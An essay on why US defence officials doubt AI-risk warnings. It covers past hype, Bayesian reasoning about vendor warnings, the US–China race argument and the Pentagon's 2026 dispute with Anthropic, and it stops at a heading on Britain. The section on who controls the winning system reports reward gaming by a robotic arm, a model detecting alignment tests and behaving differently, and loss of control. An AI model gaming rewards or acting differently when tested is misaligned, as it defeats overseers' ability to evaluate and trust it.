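An official who can't test a claim has to judge the person making it. In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began Strategic Computing, a ten-year programme that cost about $1 billion. Its managers promised the Army a vehicle that could drive itself, the Air Force an electronic assistant for pilots and the Navy a system for managing battles. The vehicle could follow roads slowly, but DARPA gave up on it before the decade ended. The research produced useful results, including a planning tool that helped move troops and supplies for the 1991 Gulf War, but not the machine intelligence that had justified the money. A lieutenant who saw the demonstrations in 1985 could have been a general by the time deep learning took off in the 2010s.

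Most people now serving are too young to remember the old disappointments, and nobody has shown that these explain today's doubts. Still, managers who may lose a promotion over one failed product learn to discount sellers' claims, which would sustain the old scepticism. One of the survey's respondents wrote that the military's tolerance for the failure of a programme is "almost zero", and others blamed a culture of risk aversion.

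AI companies sell a product while warning of a danger, so an official who finds the product disappointing may discount the warning as well. This is fair if she caught the company lying, because the lie is evidence about its honesty. But if the software merely broke down, that reflects on the company's engineering, and a company with a clumsy intelligence tool can still be right that its models help people to hack.

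Since early 2026 the Pentagon has had another reason to distrust Anthropic, a company that often warns about AI's dangers. Anthropic insisted on contract terms against using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for anything lawful. The Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk" and told staff to remove its products from national security systems, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. In August a federal judge ruled against the designation. The dispute had nothing to do with whether Anthropic's warnings were true, but the department now hears them from a supplier that sued it.

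### Last year's model

People also judge AI by the AI they use. When the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil in December 2025, officials said several companies' models would soon be on it, but Google's Gemini was the only one for almost nine months. Vincent reports that ChatGPT and Grok arrived on 31 August 2026, in versions approved for sensitive but unclassified work. ChatGPT opened with chat, files and a few related features, and its suggested uses included filling in travel forms.

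Someone who knows AI as a tool that helps with travel forms has little reason to imagine a program that breaks out of a test environment. Out-of-date experience also matters more when the technology changes quickly. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one survey respondent said. An officer who last tried a chatbot that year and caught it inventing facts accurately remembers a system that no longer exists.

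Even scientists at the weapons laboratories had this problem. Writing from Los Alamos, Generous, Cook and Pruet said in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (November 2025) that there was little ability to use the most powerful models for a broad range of important defence work. They mainly blamed a lack of computing equipment and slow policy and procurement rules.

The portal is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Gemini is one of the strongest model families in the world and anyone curious could have tried its rivals at home. The restrictions show what staff could use at work, but not how that affected their opinions.

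### Thirty per cent

Teddy Collins spent five years at DeepMind before joining the White House. He told ChinaTalk in an interview that a huge part of his job there was translation, explaining to security officials what people in Silicon Valley meant and vice versa. He often heard replies about using AI to speed up one process by 30 per cent. He called this a kind of failure in its own right, and a more common one than believing that superintelligence would change everything overnight. He was paraphrasing many conversations, and he didn't count them or name the offices.

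Collins asked about the technology as a whole, and the official, though capable, gave the answer she could defend in her post. Suppose her office takes ten days to clear a batch of documents, and software would cut this to seven. She can measure that, put it in a budget request and defend it to an auditor. If she wrote instead that AI might make the whole system of classified documents obsolete, she'd have nothing to measure, and her superiors would ask why she was speculating about other people's work.

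The structure of government also helps the hype view survive. Collins pointed out that agencies traditionally built a separate, specialised system for each job. A large AI model can do many jobs but needs a lot of computing power, so offices have to pool their resources to get the benefit. A 30 per cent benefit to one office doesn't justify the expense, and often no official is responsible for adding up the benefits across offices.

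These officials readily told Collins that AI would be important, so they would have counted as believers in a survey on that question. They express disbelief only when asked what will change.

### Plans slower than the technology

Generous and colleagues describe defence planning as relying on two paces that used to match: the pace at which a country develops its own weapons, and the pace of science, which determines what an enemy might build. Formal construction of the first American Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class will serve until late in the century. Even a modest change to a nuclear warhead takes about ten years. Planners can work this far ahead only if they can roughly foresee the science.

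The Los Alamos scientists tested this by imagining an analyst in about 2015 who had to forecast a few breakthroughs from the rate of progress at the time. One was predicting the shapes of proteins, which matters for defence against biological weapons. Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of the best predictions for the hardest proteins rose from about 14 to 32 per cent. At that rate, the analyst would have expected near-perfect predictions in the 2070s. DeepMind's AlphaFold achieved them within a few years, so the analyst would have been wrong by half a century despite working carefully from good data.

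(These are favourable examples for AI, since the scientists chose fields in which it had already succeeded. A similar exercise with driverless cars in 2015 would have made the cautious analyst look wise.)

Budgeting is also slow, because the Pentagon begins to prepare a budget about two years before it can spend the money. An office that was alarmed by Claude Mythos in April 2026 would normally have had to seek money in the budget that starts in October 2027, by which time Mythos will be old. Officials from five departments and agencies, including Defense, told GAO that traditional acquisition timeframes were among their chief difficulties in buying AI.

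Slow budgets make it convenient to believe that AI is hype, though they don't create that belief by themselves. A planner who accepts a warning about AI has to reopen a plan that took years to agree, using a forecast that may change again in six months, and she can't get money for the changes until the year after next. If she decides the warning is exaggerated, she can get on with her work, so she may drift towards that belief without being dishonest.

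Danzig calls the military "schizophrenic" about time. It attends to this week's needs, such as munitions for Ukraine, and dreams about technology that will solve everything in some distant year. AI requires attention from month to month or year to year, and few people's jobs run on that scale. His dispute in the 1990s over waiting for a vaccine against every biological threat shows how people reject an available tool in favour of an imagined one. The existing anthrax vaccine had known drawbacks, and any real product looks worse than a universal vaccine that nobody has made and whose drawbacks nobody has seen. An officer who turns down today's error-prone AI because something far better is coming has a very high opinion of AI's future, but she will make no preparations for it, just like a colleague who thinks it's all hype.

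### What no service owns

A language model's output depends on its weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each input counts. Danzig thinks bureaucracies have weights too. The Army is built around land warfare, the Navy around sea warfare, and the Air Force and Space Force around air and space. When the services argue over budgets and promotions, each has generals or admirals to speak for its kind of warfare. When he was interviewed in July 2025, cyber warfare had no service of its own, so he thought it counted for too little in the final decision, even if everybody in the room was reasonable.

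Many people who work at Cyber Command do not build their careers there. Many of its civilians come from the National Security Agency, where they train and win promotion as intelligence specialists, and they return after two or three years. Military staff rotate in the same way. Danzig says special operations forces avoided this problem because the services had already developed and promoted officers who spent their careers in that work. He thinks the problem is even broader with AI.

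In private business, competition would eventually correct such a mistake. Nine out of ten start-ups fail and the tenth outperforms the old firm, but as Danzig observes, nobody is founding alternative navies. He thinks change requires civilian leaders who push for it and senior officers who want it, and that Congress can speed up or slow down their efforts but can't direct them.

The Pentagon has a central AI office, renamed on President Trump's orders, but it isn't a service with its own budget and promotions. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that experts want the office to tell the public more, as it did under its old name. Danzig's explanation accounts for the neglect of cyber defence and perhaps of loss of control, which no service has to fight. It accounts less well for the rapid spread of chatbots across the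 department, which happened because civilian leaders wanted it.

### Why people discount true warnings

Long before the debate over AI risk, the political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that officials fit new information into what they already believe. He thought this could be reasonable, because a scientist who abandoned a good theory at every odd reading would never learn anything, and neither would an intelligence analyst. But a wrong belief can survive a great deal of contrary evidence if it comes in small pieces, because people can explain each piece away. Jervis suggested that the same evidence is harder to explain away when it arrives all at once.

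AI's progress fits this account well. An official could say that beating a Go champion was only a game, that writing essays was only imitation and that proving theorems was only mathematics. Each remark was partly true, and together they let her watch ten years of progress without changing her mind. However, Jervis's argument explains why people hold on to beliefs, not whose beliefs are wrong. It applies equally to someone who has been sure since 2016 that AGI is imminent and finds confirmation in every new chatbot.

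Securitization theory, which Ole Wæver, Barry Buzan and their colleagues developed in the 1990s, pays more attention to the audience. A speaker presents something as a threat to survival and asks for measures outside ordinary politics, and the issue becomes a matter of security only if the audience agrees. Lindsay uses the word more loosely, for exaggeration that serves somebody's interests, such as talk of catastrophic cyber war, which gets more attention than everyday espionage. The original theory doesn't assume that the threat is exaggerated, but it does give a reason to look at what the speaker wants. Those who warned of loss of control in 2024 asked for a legal limit on computing power. Few people in Washington wanted one, and it's easier to reject the threat than to admit it and still refuse the limit.

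Historians of surprise attacks come closest to giving practical advice. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter showed that the American government had received many signs of Japan's plans, but they were mixed with so many misleading ones that they were obvious only afterwards. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Erik Dahl compared successful surprise attacks with foiled ones and found that leaders seldom act on broad strategic warnings, even correct ones, but do act on precise warnings about a particular plot if they are already inclined to listen.

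By that standard most warnings about AI are weak, because they give no date, place or culprit. The Los Alamos scientists are a useful example because they work inside the system and have no product to sell. They admitted that the laboratories had "so far not been effective" in warning that the existing defence plans might fail. They also chose to write about the general conditions that produce threats, partly because it's often easier to warn about a class of threats than to work out one in detail. If Dahl is right, that choice made their warning easier to ignore. They did ask for a large new computing centre for the laboratories, so a suspicious reader could still have thought they were as self-interested as vendors.

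This research has a weakness that matters here. It mostly begins with real attacks and plots, so the scholars know from the start which warnings deserved attention. Officials don't, and they remember the alarms that turned out to be false. (The scientists who warned of nuclear fission and the early experts on computer attack met doubt as well, and they were right.)

### Alarms that turned out to be false

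In August 1958 American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 a year or two later. John F. Kennedy made a "missile gap" an issue in his presidential campaign. By September 1961 American satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, and the agencies reduced their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States was well ahead. The Air Force, which had argued for some of the highest estimates, was due to get most of the new American missiles.

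The 2002 intelligence error about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction helped to start a war. Much of the case that Iraq had mobile germ laboratories came from one Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball, whom German intelligence controlled and American analysts had not interviewed. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles. Jervis concluded in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that better analysis would probably have made the agencies less certain, without leading them to the opposite view. Officials who learned from this to distrust frightening claims from sources they can't question drew a sensible lesson, and most claims about unreleased AI models are of that kind.

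Predictions of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" go back to the 1990s, and Defense Secretary Leon Panetta gave a well-known version in 2012, but the attack didn't come. Michael Sulmeyer, a former head of cyber policy at the Pentagon, explains why in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026). Attackers couldn't confidently predict the effects of their operations, secrecy rules hindered them, and above all they lacked enough experts to run sophisticated attacks on a large scale. So cyber attacks rarely had the broad and lasting effects that theorists, journalists and the government had expected.

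Sulmeyer thinks AI will weaken these limits, especially the shortage of experts. If he is right, the false alarms of the last 30 years are a poor guide to the next few years. Sceptics who remember that the prediction failed, but not why, will expect it to keep failing because they can't check whether the reason still holds.

### What a warning is worth

A sceptic might hear many warnings about AI and hardly change her mind, as a simple calculation can show. Suppose the rear admiral who wants AI on every ship thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of serious danger from AI in the next few years. An AI company then announces that its technology is dangerous. She thinks there is a 90 per cent chance the company would announce this if it were true. But she also thinks the warning is good marketing, so she puts the chance of hearing it even if there were no danger at 70 per cent. On these figures,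 the announcement should raise her estimate of the danger only from 10 to 12.5 per cent.

Imagine 100 cases like hers. The danger is real in 10 of them, and the company gives a warning in 9 of those. There is no danger in the other 90, and the company gives a warning in 63. She hears a warning in 72 cases altogether, and the danger is real in 9. In the usual notation of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

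P(danger | warning) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.72 = 12.5%

Her belief has risen by two and a half points. A warning that she would probably have heard anyway carries little information, so she isn't being stubborn.

Now suppose her own service tests the technology instead. Its testers report a danger 90 per cent of the time if there is one, and 10 per cent of the time if there isn't. In 100 cases they raise 9 true alarms and 9 false ones, so a positive finding raises her estimate of the probability of danger from 10 to 50 per cent. Their findings are stronger evidence than the company's because they rarely report a danger that doesn't exist, though they are no better at reporting a real one.

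More warnings from companies add little evidence. If ten companies each decided independently to give the same warning, her confidence in it ought to rise to about 58 per cent. But the companies share a motive, so once she has heard one warning she expects the rest, and the tenth adds almost nothing.

The example also shows the effect of neglecting testing. Suppose the test unit is so understaffed that it reports a danger 60 per cent of the time when there is one and 40 per cent of the time when there isn't. A positive finding then raises her belief only to about 14 per cent, barely more than the company's announcement did. She'd be right to stay sceptical, because her own service had understaffed the unit. A good unit would also be useful to her as a sceptic, because if it found nothing, her belief should fall to about 1 per cent.

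The numbers are invented, and 90 against 10 is generous, since the wrong estimate about Iraq came from the government's own analysts. Belief is also only part of the explanation, because people who keep nuclear bombers ready for a war they consider unlikely would normally act on a 10 per cent chance of serious danger.

### Is it simply good judgement?

These explanations all treat disbelief as a fault. Lindsay, who distrusts the motives behind talk of superintelligence, would object. He thinks even the companies' support for safety rules is convenient for them, because rules make it harder for smaller firms to compete. He also thinks the forecasts look precise but rest on dubious assumptions. If he's right, an official who dismisses the latest warning is doing her job. Acting on it could do harm, because Lindsay expects a rush into AI to leave the armed forces investing too little in people.

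This defends individual sceptics well, but it describes their institutions less well. An institution with sound judgement would discount a vendor's flattering claims as heavily as its frightening ones, and the record doesn't show that. The analyst who asked a chatbot about the Chinese ship's cargo believed the answer, and others began to plan a boarding. The department that treats warnings about AI as salesmanship also made the companies' products available to three million people while most posts in its responsible AI division were empty. An institution that can't test AI is likely to contain plenty of sceptical admirals and credulous analysts, though they are different people and neither is responsible for the other.

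Reasonable sceptics should also change their minds when good evidence arrives. That was hard to see in June 2026, when the government's own evaluation of Mythos seems to have counted for little. But the officials were deciding what to do about a model and may not have doubted its abilities at all. A fairer check would be to ask sceptics beforehand which test result would persuade them, run the test, and see whether they change their minds.

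Comparing people with different access to AI models is another way to tell the two readings apart. If disbelief comes from using weak or restricted tools, people who get the strongest models should lose it faster than similar colleagues who don't. If it comes from good judgement, better access should leave it unchanged or even strengthen it, as users discover the models' faults. The Pentagon could have tested this on 31 August by giving the new models to some offices a few months before others and asking both groups the same questions. Nobody has published a comparison of this kind, and the survey of 111 professionals can't substitute for one because of how the institute chose them.

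## How warnings of danger become arguments for speed

Many senior officials do not think AI is hype. In 2026, officials at the top of the American government most often responded to warnings about AI by agreeing that it is extremely powerful, rejecting the danger or leaving it for later, and concluding that the country must go faster. They reasoned that the more AI can do, the worse it would be if China had it first.

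### What the Pentagon meant by "alignment"

The clearest official statement of this view is the AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026. The Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Defense Department, issued it as a six-page memorandum. It describes military AI as a race and orders every part of the department to become "AI-first". Seven "pace-setting projects", including one on AI agents that help plan battles, are meant to serve as examples. The department must be able to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of public release, and a board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by law. The strategy lists testing and evaluation, along with contracting and hiring, among the areas where "blockers" must be removed.

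The memorandum does not mention AGI. It describes a race to adopt AI that companies already sell rather than to build something much more powerful.

Its most quoted line is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" for whether a system pursues the goals people intended. If Hegseth meant this, he was accepting, for the sake of speed, AI that might not do what commanders want. But in large organisations "alignment" also means agreement between offices. If he meant that, he was telling his staff to stop waiting for everyone to agree.

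The memorandum does not define the word, but the context favours the second meaning. The sentence appears in a paragraph about how quickly the department learns and puts things into use, just before an order to measure deployment speed. The memorandum uses the verb "align" twice elsewhere, both times about matching one policy to another. Hegseth repeated the line in a speech three days later. In the official transcript, the Department of War's *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, it comes right after a complaint about "staffing and committee cycles" that take months or years.

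The technical meaning could also be intended. Anyone who drafts an AI strategy has probably come across the term, and "risks" is an odd word for a lack of consensus. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper on alignment and national security, quotes the sentence as a statement about AI systems. The Navy adopted the same trade-off in its own strategy in July. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* also takes the trade-off to be about the systems, although the Navy placed it in a passage on risk assessments and organisational hurdles.

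The organisational meaning seems somewhat more likely, so people who quote the line as proof that the Pentagon knowingly chose misaligned AI are overreading it. But the two meanings differ less in practice than they appear to, because some of the approvals that Hegseth wants his staff to hurry through would catch a system pursuing the wrong goal.

The strategy addresses responsible AI under a heading that puts "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism". It rejects models with "ideological 'tuning'" and gives officials 180 days to add the words "any lawful use" to AI contracts. In his speech Hegseth defined responsible AI as truthful AI that the department uses securely and legally. That definition covers how people use a system but largely leaves out what a system might do on its own. Defense One covered the strategy under the headline *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new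 AI-acceleration strategy* (2026).

Orders to move quickly proved hard to carry out. Navy and Marine Corps officials told a conference in February that they were struggling to balance speed with safety (MeriTalk, 2026). The seven projects were due to hold their first demonstrations by July, but the department missed that deadline and had said nothing about their progress by mid-August, according to Kane and Chaudhry (2026) in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. They also criticise a presidential memorandum of 5 June, which made "assurance" (that AI should be reliable and controllable) one of its four pillars. The memorandum neither assigned this work to an office nor funded it, yet still required new models within a month. Kane and Chaudhry argue that hurried testing defeats its own purpose, because operators will avoid a tool if nobody can tell them how it fails.

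### Three replies in September

In early September Jacob Coxon, an engineer who had left Anthropic, wrote on social media that many people in the industry expect AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post had more than 150 million views when Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, answered it at a defence industry conference on 10 September. Michael said it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop" in which AI puts 40 per cent of Americans out of work and then destroys humanity. He connected this to fear of data centres and of change. According to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher’s AI Warning* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report, he thought the free market, industry cooperation and engagement with the government could reduce the harms.

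Michael explained why people are frightened, but that does not settle whether Coxon was right. His faith in the market is reasonable for software that breaks, because customers leave. It is less reasonable for a disaster that would hurt everyone, because a company that cuts corners keeps all the profit and bears only a small part of the risk.

Two days later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling on developers to slow the pace at which they make AI more capable. Elon Musk and Sam Altman also supported a slowdown. On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development until safeguards were in place. That day the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that every technology carries risks but that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". He spoke a few hours before the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, was due in the United States.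 MeriTalk reported that Stanley also called the department's AI service, GenAI.mil, a huge win, with up to two million users a week.

"Unilateral" fairly describes a bill that would bind only American developers. But Sanders had also asked Trump and Xi to negotiate a pause together, and Stanley's phrase doesn't address that proposal. "Disarmament" poorly describes Amodei's proposal, since he wanted to slow the improvement of future models and was not asking the Pentagon to hand back the ones it had.

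President Trump called opposition to AI and to data centres a "SICK conspiracy" and argued that American restrictions would benefit China. In calling it a conspiracy, he questioned his critics' motives without answering their claims, but his argument about China is a serious one.

On 29 September, Trump signed an accord of voluntary commitments with several AI companies and ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order did not change the legal definition of AI. The Pentagon has since renamed its central AI office on the president's orders. Terrill reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026) that some experts find the new term more aspirational than accurate.

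Many of the researchers who used "superintelligence" in its older sense warned about it. The government now uses the same word for a chatbot that helps with travel forms, which makes those warnings harder to discuss. An officer who hears that superintelligence might escape human control can reply, truthfully by the government's usage, that the department has been running it for a year.

### The race argument

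These replies rest on an argument with four premises: the rival will not stop, a lead is decisive, a lead can last, and the winner will control the system. Officials seldom state the last one. In its strongest form, the argument holds only if all four are true. Someone who is 80 per cent sure of each premise, given the ones before it, should be only about 41 per cent sure of all four (0.8⁴).

The evidence that China will not stop is mostly about its ambitions. According to The Cipher Brief, American intelligence agencies judged in March 2026 that Beijing aims to displace the United States as the world leader in AI by 2030. The best objection is that nobody has seriously tried to find out whether China would stop if the United States did too. Each country may be racing partly because it expects the other to race. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced in May that the two governments would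 set up a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors, so they can at least talk about the subject.

Defenders of the premise can answer that both governments would have to give up far more for a pause than to keep AI from terrorists, and that a pause would be easy to break in secret. Bessent added that the Chinese were willing to talk only "because we are in the lead". If he is right, slowing down first would give up the lead needed to get an agreement.

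An invented example shows how much depends on this premise. Suppose the United States has a 70 per cent chance of building very powerful AI first if both countries race or both slow down, but a 50 per cent chance if it slows down alone. The country that builds it first has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system if it raced, and a 5 per cent chance if it slowed down.

| | Someone loses control | China wins and keeps control | US wins and keeps control |
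|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 15% | 25.5% | 59.5% |
| Only the US slows down | 10% | 42.5% | 47.5% |
| Both slow down | 5% | 28.5% | 66.5% |

If the United States slowed down alone, the chance of a loss of control would fall by 5 percentage points and the chance of a Chinese victory would rise by 17. That would be worthwhile only for someone who thinks losing control would be more than 3.4 times as bad as losing to China. If both countries slowed down, the chance of a loss of control would fall by 10 points and the chance of a Chinese victory would rise by only 3, which would be worthwhile even for someone who thinks losing control would be a third as bad as losing to China. On these numbers, Stanley could be right about unilateral disarmament and still have no case against a joint pause, if one is possible. People who think losing control could mean extinction would consider it far more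 than 3.4 times as bad as losing to China, so they would favour slowing down even alone.

The example's second premise is that whoever develops the technology first wins the contest. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* describes a debate in which one team argued that falling behind in technology is the most dangerous risk of all and that moving first is the best deterrent. But an army has to adopt a technology before it can win with it. According to estimates in The Cipher Brief, Chinese models trail the best American ones by three to seven months, while armed forces take years to turn AI into an advantage on the battlefield. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), in a study of drones by a former Army aviation officer, expects adoption to be hardest in physical autonomous systems. If both are right, a few months' lead in models gives most of the military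 little advantage.

The best reply is that armed forces can use AI for some tasks with hardly any adaptation. A small team could use a better model to attack an enemy's networks within days. AI can also speed up a war that an army already knows how to fight. Kane and Chaudhry report that in the war with Iran, Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through a Palantir targeting system, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, more than twice the tempo of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This is impressive, but it is evidence for adopting AI well rather than for having a model seven months ahead of a rival's, since Iran was not such a rival.

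A lead also has to last long enough to use. Hegseth conceded in his SpaceX speech that rivals can read American research, copy inventions and "distill" American models by training their own on the outputs. He thought they could not copy a culture of open research. That culture may help the United States invent the next model, but it does not protect the current one. Outsiders do not know how large the lead is, because Chinese companies keep some models private. American policy has also been inconsistent. In the spring the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, though no chips had arrived when The Cipher Brief wrote about them.

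Defenders of pursuing a lead can say that it does not have to be permanent if the leader keeps renewing it, and that it may grow if AI speeds up its own development. They can also say that a lead is worth having because it lets the leader slow down when necessary. A country seven months ahead could take three months to test a dangerous model and still be first. This may be the best reason to want a lead, but it doesn't help an official who insists that the country must never slow down.

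### Who controls the winner's system

The argument depends most on its fourth premise, which is also the least defended. A country gains nothing by winning the race if its system pursues some other goal. CNAS explains why faster progress might not help. Improving a system's abilities makes it better if it is merely unreliable, but if a targeting system has learned to pick the wrong targets, the same improvement may make it better at finding them.

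Testing may not reveal the problem. In one experiment that CNAS describes, people watched a robotic arm through a camera and rewarded it for grasping objects. The arm learned to put itself between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping. More capable models can also detect when they are being tested. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, showed signs of this in more than 80 per cent of cases on some alignment tests, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor. When researchers suppressed the parts of the model linked to detecting tests, it misbehaved more.

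Optimists reply that control has often improved along with ability. CNAS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have each followed a badly behaved model with stronger ones that misbehaved less. The military can also restrict what a system can access. CNAS accepts both points but expects the restrictions to weaken, because a model that plans operations well is more useful once it is connected to the command system. It finds that the remedies have so far kept up with the models in some cases but not in others.

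Some people answer more bluntly that a Chinese system could escape too, and that Americans would at least be more careful. The race weakens this reply because it doesn't leave Americans time to be careful.

Mark Beall, the former Pentagon official, avoids much of this confusion by separating two races. One is the contest with China for economic and military supremacy. The other is the race towards superintelligence, against time and "our own creations". Beall warns that conflating them "invites catastrophe", and wants the United States to dominate the first without causing a disaster in the second.

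His proposals seem contradictory because they address two different races. In the contest with China, he wants tighter export controls, much faster military adoption and a Defense Department that is "twice as lethal at half the cost". In the race to AGI, he wants spending on alignment research on the scale of the Manhattan Project, shutdown mechanisms that no AI can override, and a treaty with China. He says the AGI race "cannot be won with China—only survived" because he believes nobody yet knows how to build advanced AI that people can reliably steer.

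The distinction is imperfect because the same companies compete in both races with the same models. A new model that helps the Navy plan patrols may also speed up AI research. Still, a government could keep the races partly separate by adopting existing models quickly while demanding much more evidence before companies train far stronger ones. Most of Hegseth's strategy concerns the first race, and an official could carry it out while supporting limits on the second. In September, however, Stanley and Michael spoke as though there were only one race.

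### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon encountered AI safety arguments mainly through a contract dispute with Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms had always barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, and the department had not treated these restrictions as a security risk.

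In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the US defence department began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department demanded that Anthropic drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. Amodei and Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language for three months.

Amodei defended the restriction on autonomous weapons by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough for them and that a mistake could be grave. The company defended the restriction on surveillance by arguing that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. These are claims about engineering and politics, and neither involves superintelligence or AI escaping human control.

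Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to provide what it needs for national defence. Amodei replied publicly that the company "cannot in good conscience" accept.

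About an hour before the deadline, Trump posted that a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" would not dictate how the military fights, and ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. On 3 March he formally found that Claude was a supply chain risk, and six days later Anthropic sued in two courts.

The government has arguments beyond the insults. A commander who relies on software during an operation cannot stop to negotiate with its supplier. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to Trump, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. There is also a democratic argument, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company.

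Anthropic said it agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. It said it had never objected to a particular operation, and it offered to help the department move to another supplier. Its limits existed only in the contract, because it could neither see how the military used Claude nor switch it off. In its view, the government could have bought from someone else but had instead punished the company for speaking about safety.

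The courts have disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. She noted that the department had dropped its claim that Anthropic kept a "backdoor" into its software, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security just before declaring it a danger.

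On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under a different law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the statute in the California case requires an "adversary" who might commit sabotage, while the one in Washington covers any person who might "manipulate" how a product works. The majority held that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but thought the law's application depends on what Anthropic does, not why. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that Hegseth celebrated the decision,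 which lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude.

This latest ruling may not be the last. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree.

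### Safety as obstruction

The dispute gave officials a way to answer a safety argument without examining it. In January Amodei told Michael what Claude could not do reliably, a claim that testers could have checked. By late February they were arguing about who gives orders to the military, a question most officers consider settled. Michael was still framing the issue that way in September, when he said that the department needs software "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes the presidential memorandum of June as partly an effort to stop other companies from doing what Anthropic did.

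Safety arguments also became evidence against the company that made them. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude was unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Safety researchers have said similar things for years. But if unpredictability is a reason to exclude Claude, it is also a reason to worry about its replacements. On 1 May the Pentagon had raised the number of AI suppliers on its most secret networks from one to eight. In November, Thayer's think tank urged the court to leave the ruling alone and cited Anthropic's own statements about the threat advanced AI poses to the world, according to Foretek's *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (2026).

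It is much less clear that the dispute changed anyone's mind. Hegseth had already dismissed "Utopian Idealism" in January, before the public break but some months into the contract talks. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and so did former senior national security officials, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They may have been defending the rule of law more than the company's views on AI. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, questioned whether "careful analysis or political considerations" lay behind the ban, Common Dreams reported.

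The survey of 111 security professionals opened two months after the ban, and slightly more of them prioritised safety than speed. They had not been asked the same question before the ban, so the survey cannot show whether the dispute changed their views. Most of them also knew enough about AI policy to distinguish a clause about surveillance from a warning about loss of control. An officer who read only the headlines may have concluded just that "AI safety" is a reason suppliers give for refusing orders.

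## How Britain, Canada and China have responded

In Britain, arguments about AI risk reached the security agencies through a government laboratory that runs its own tests on AI models. Its advisers have included the head of GCHQ, the electronic spying and cyber security agency. Canada has no company developing the most advanced AI models, and some of its officials have considered the risks by imagining possible futures. Chinese officials have expressed fears of uncontrollable AI in writing, but outsiders can't easily tell how seriously the country's leaders take those fears.

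### Britain's testers

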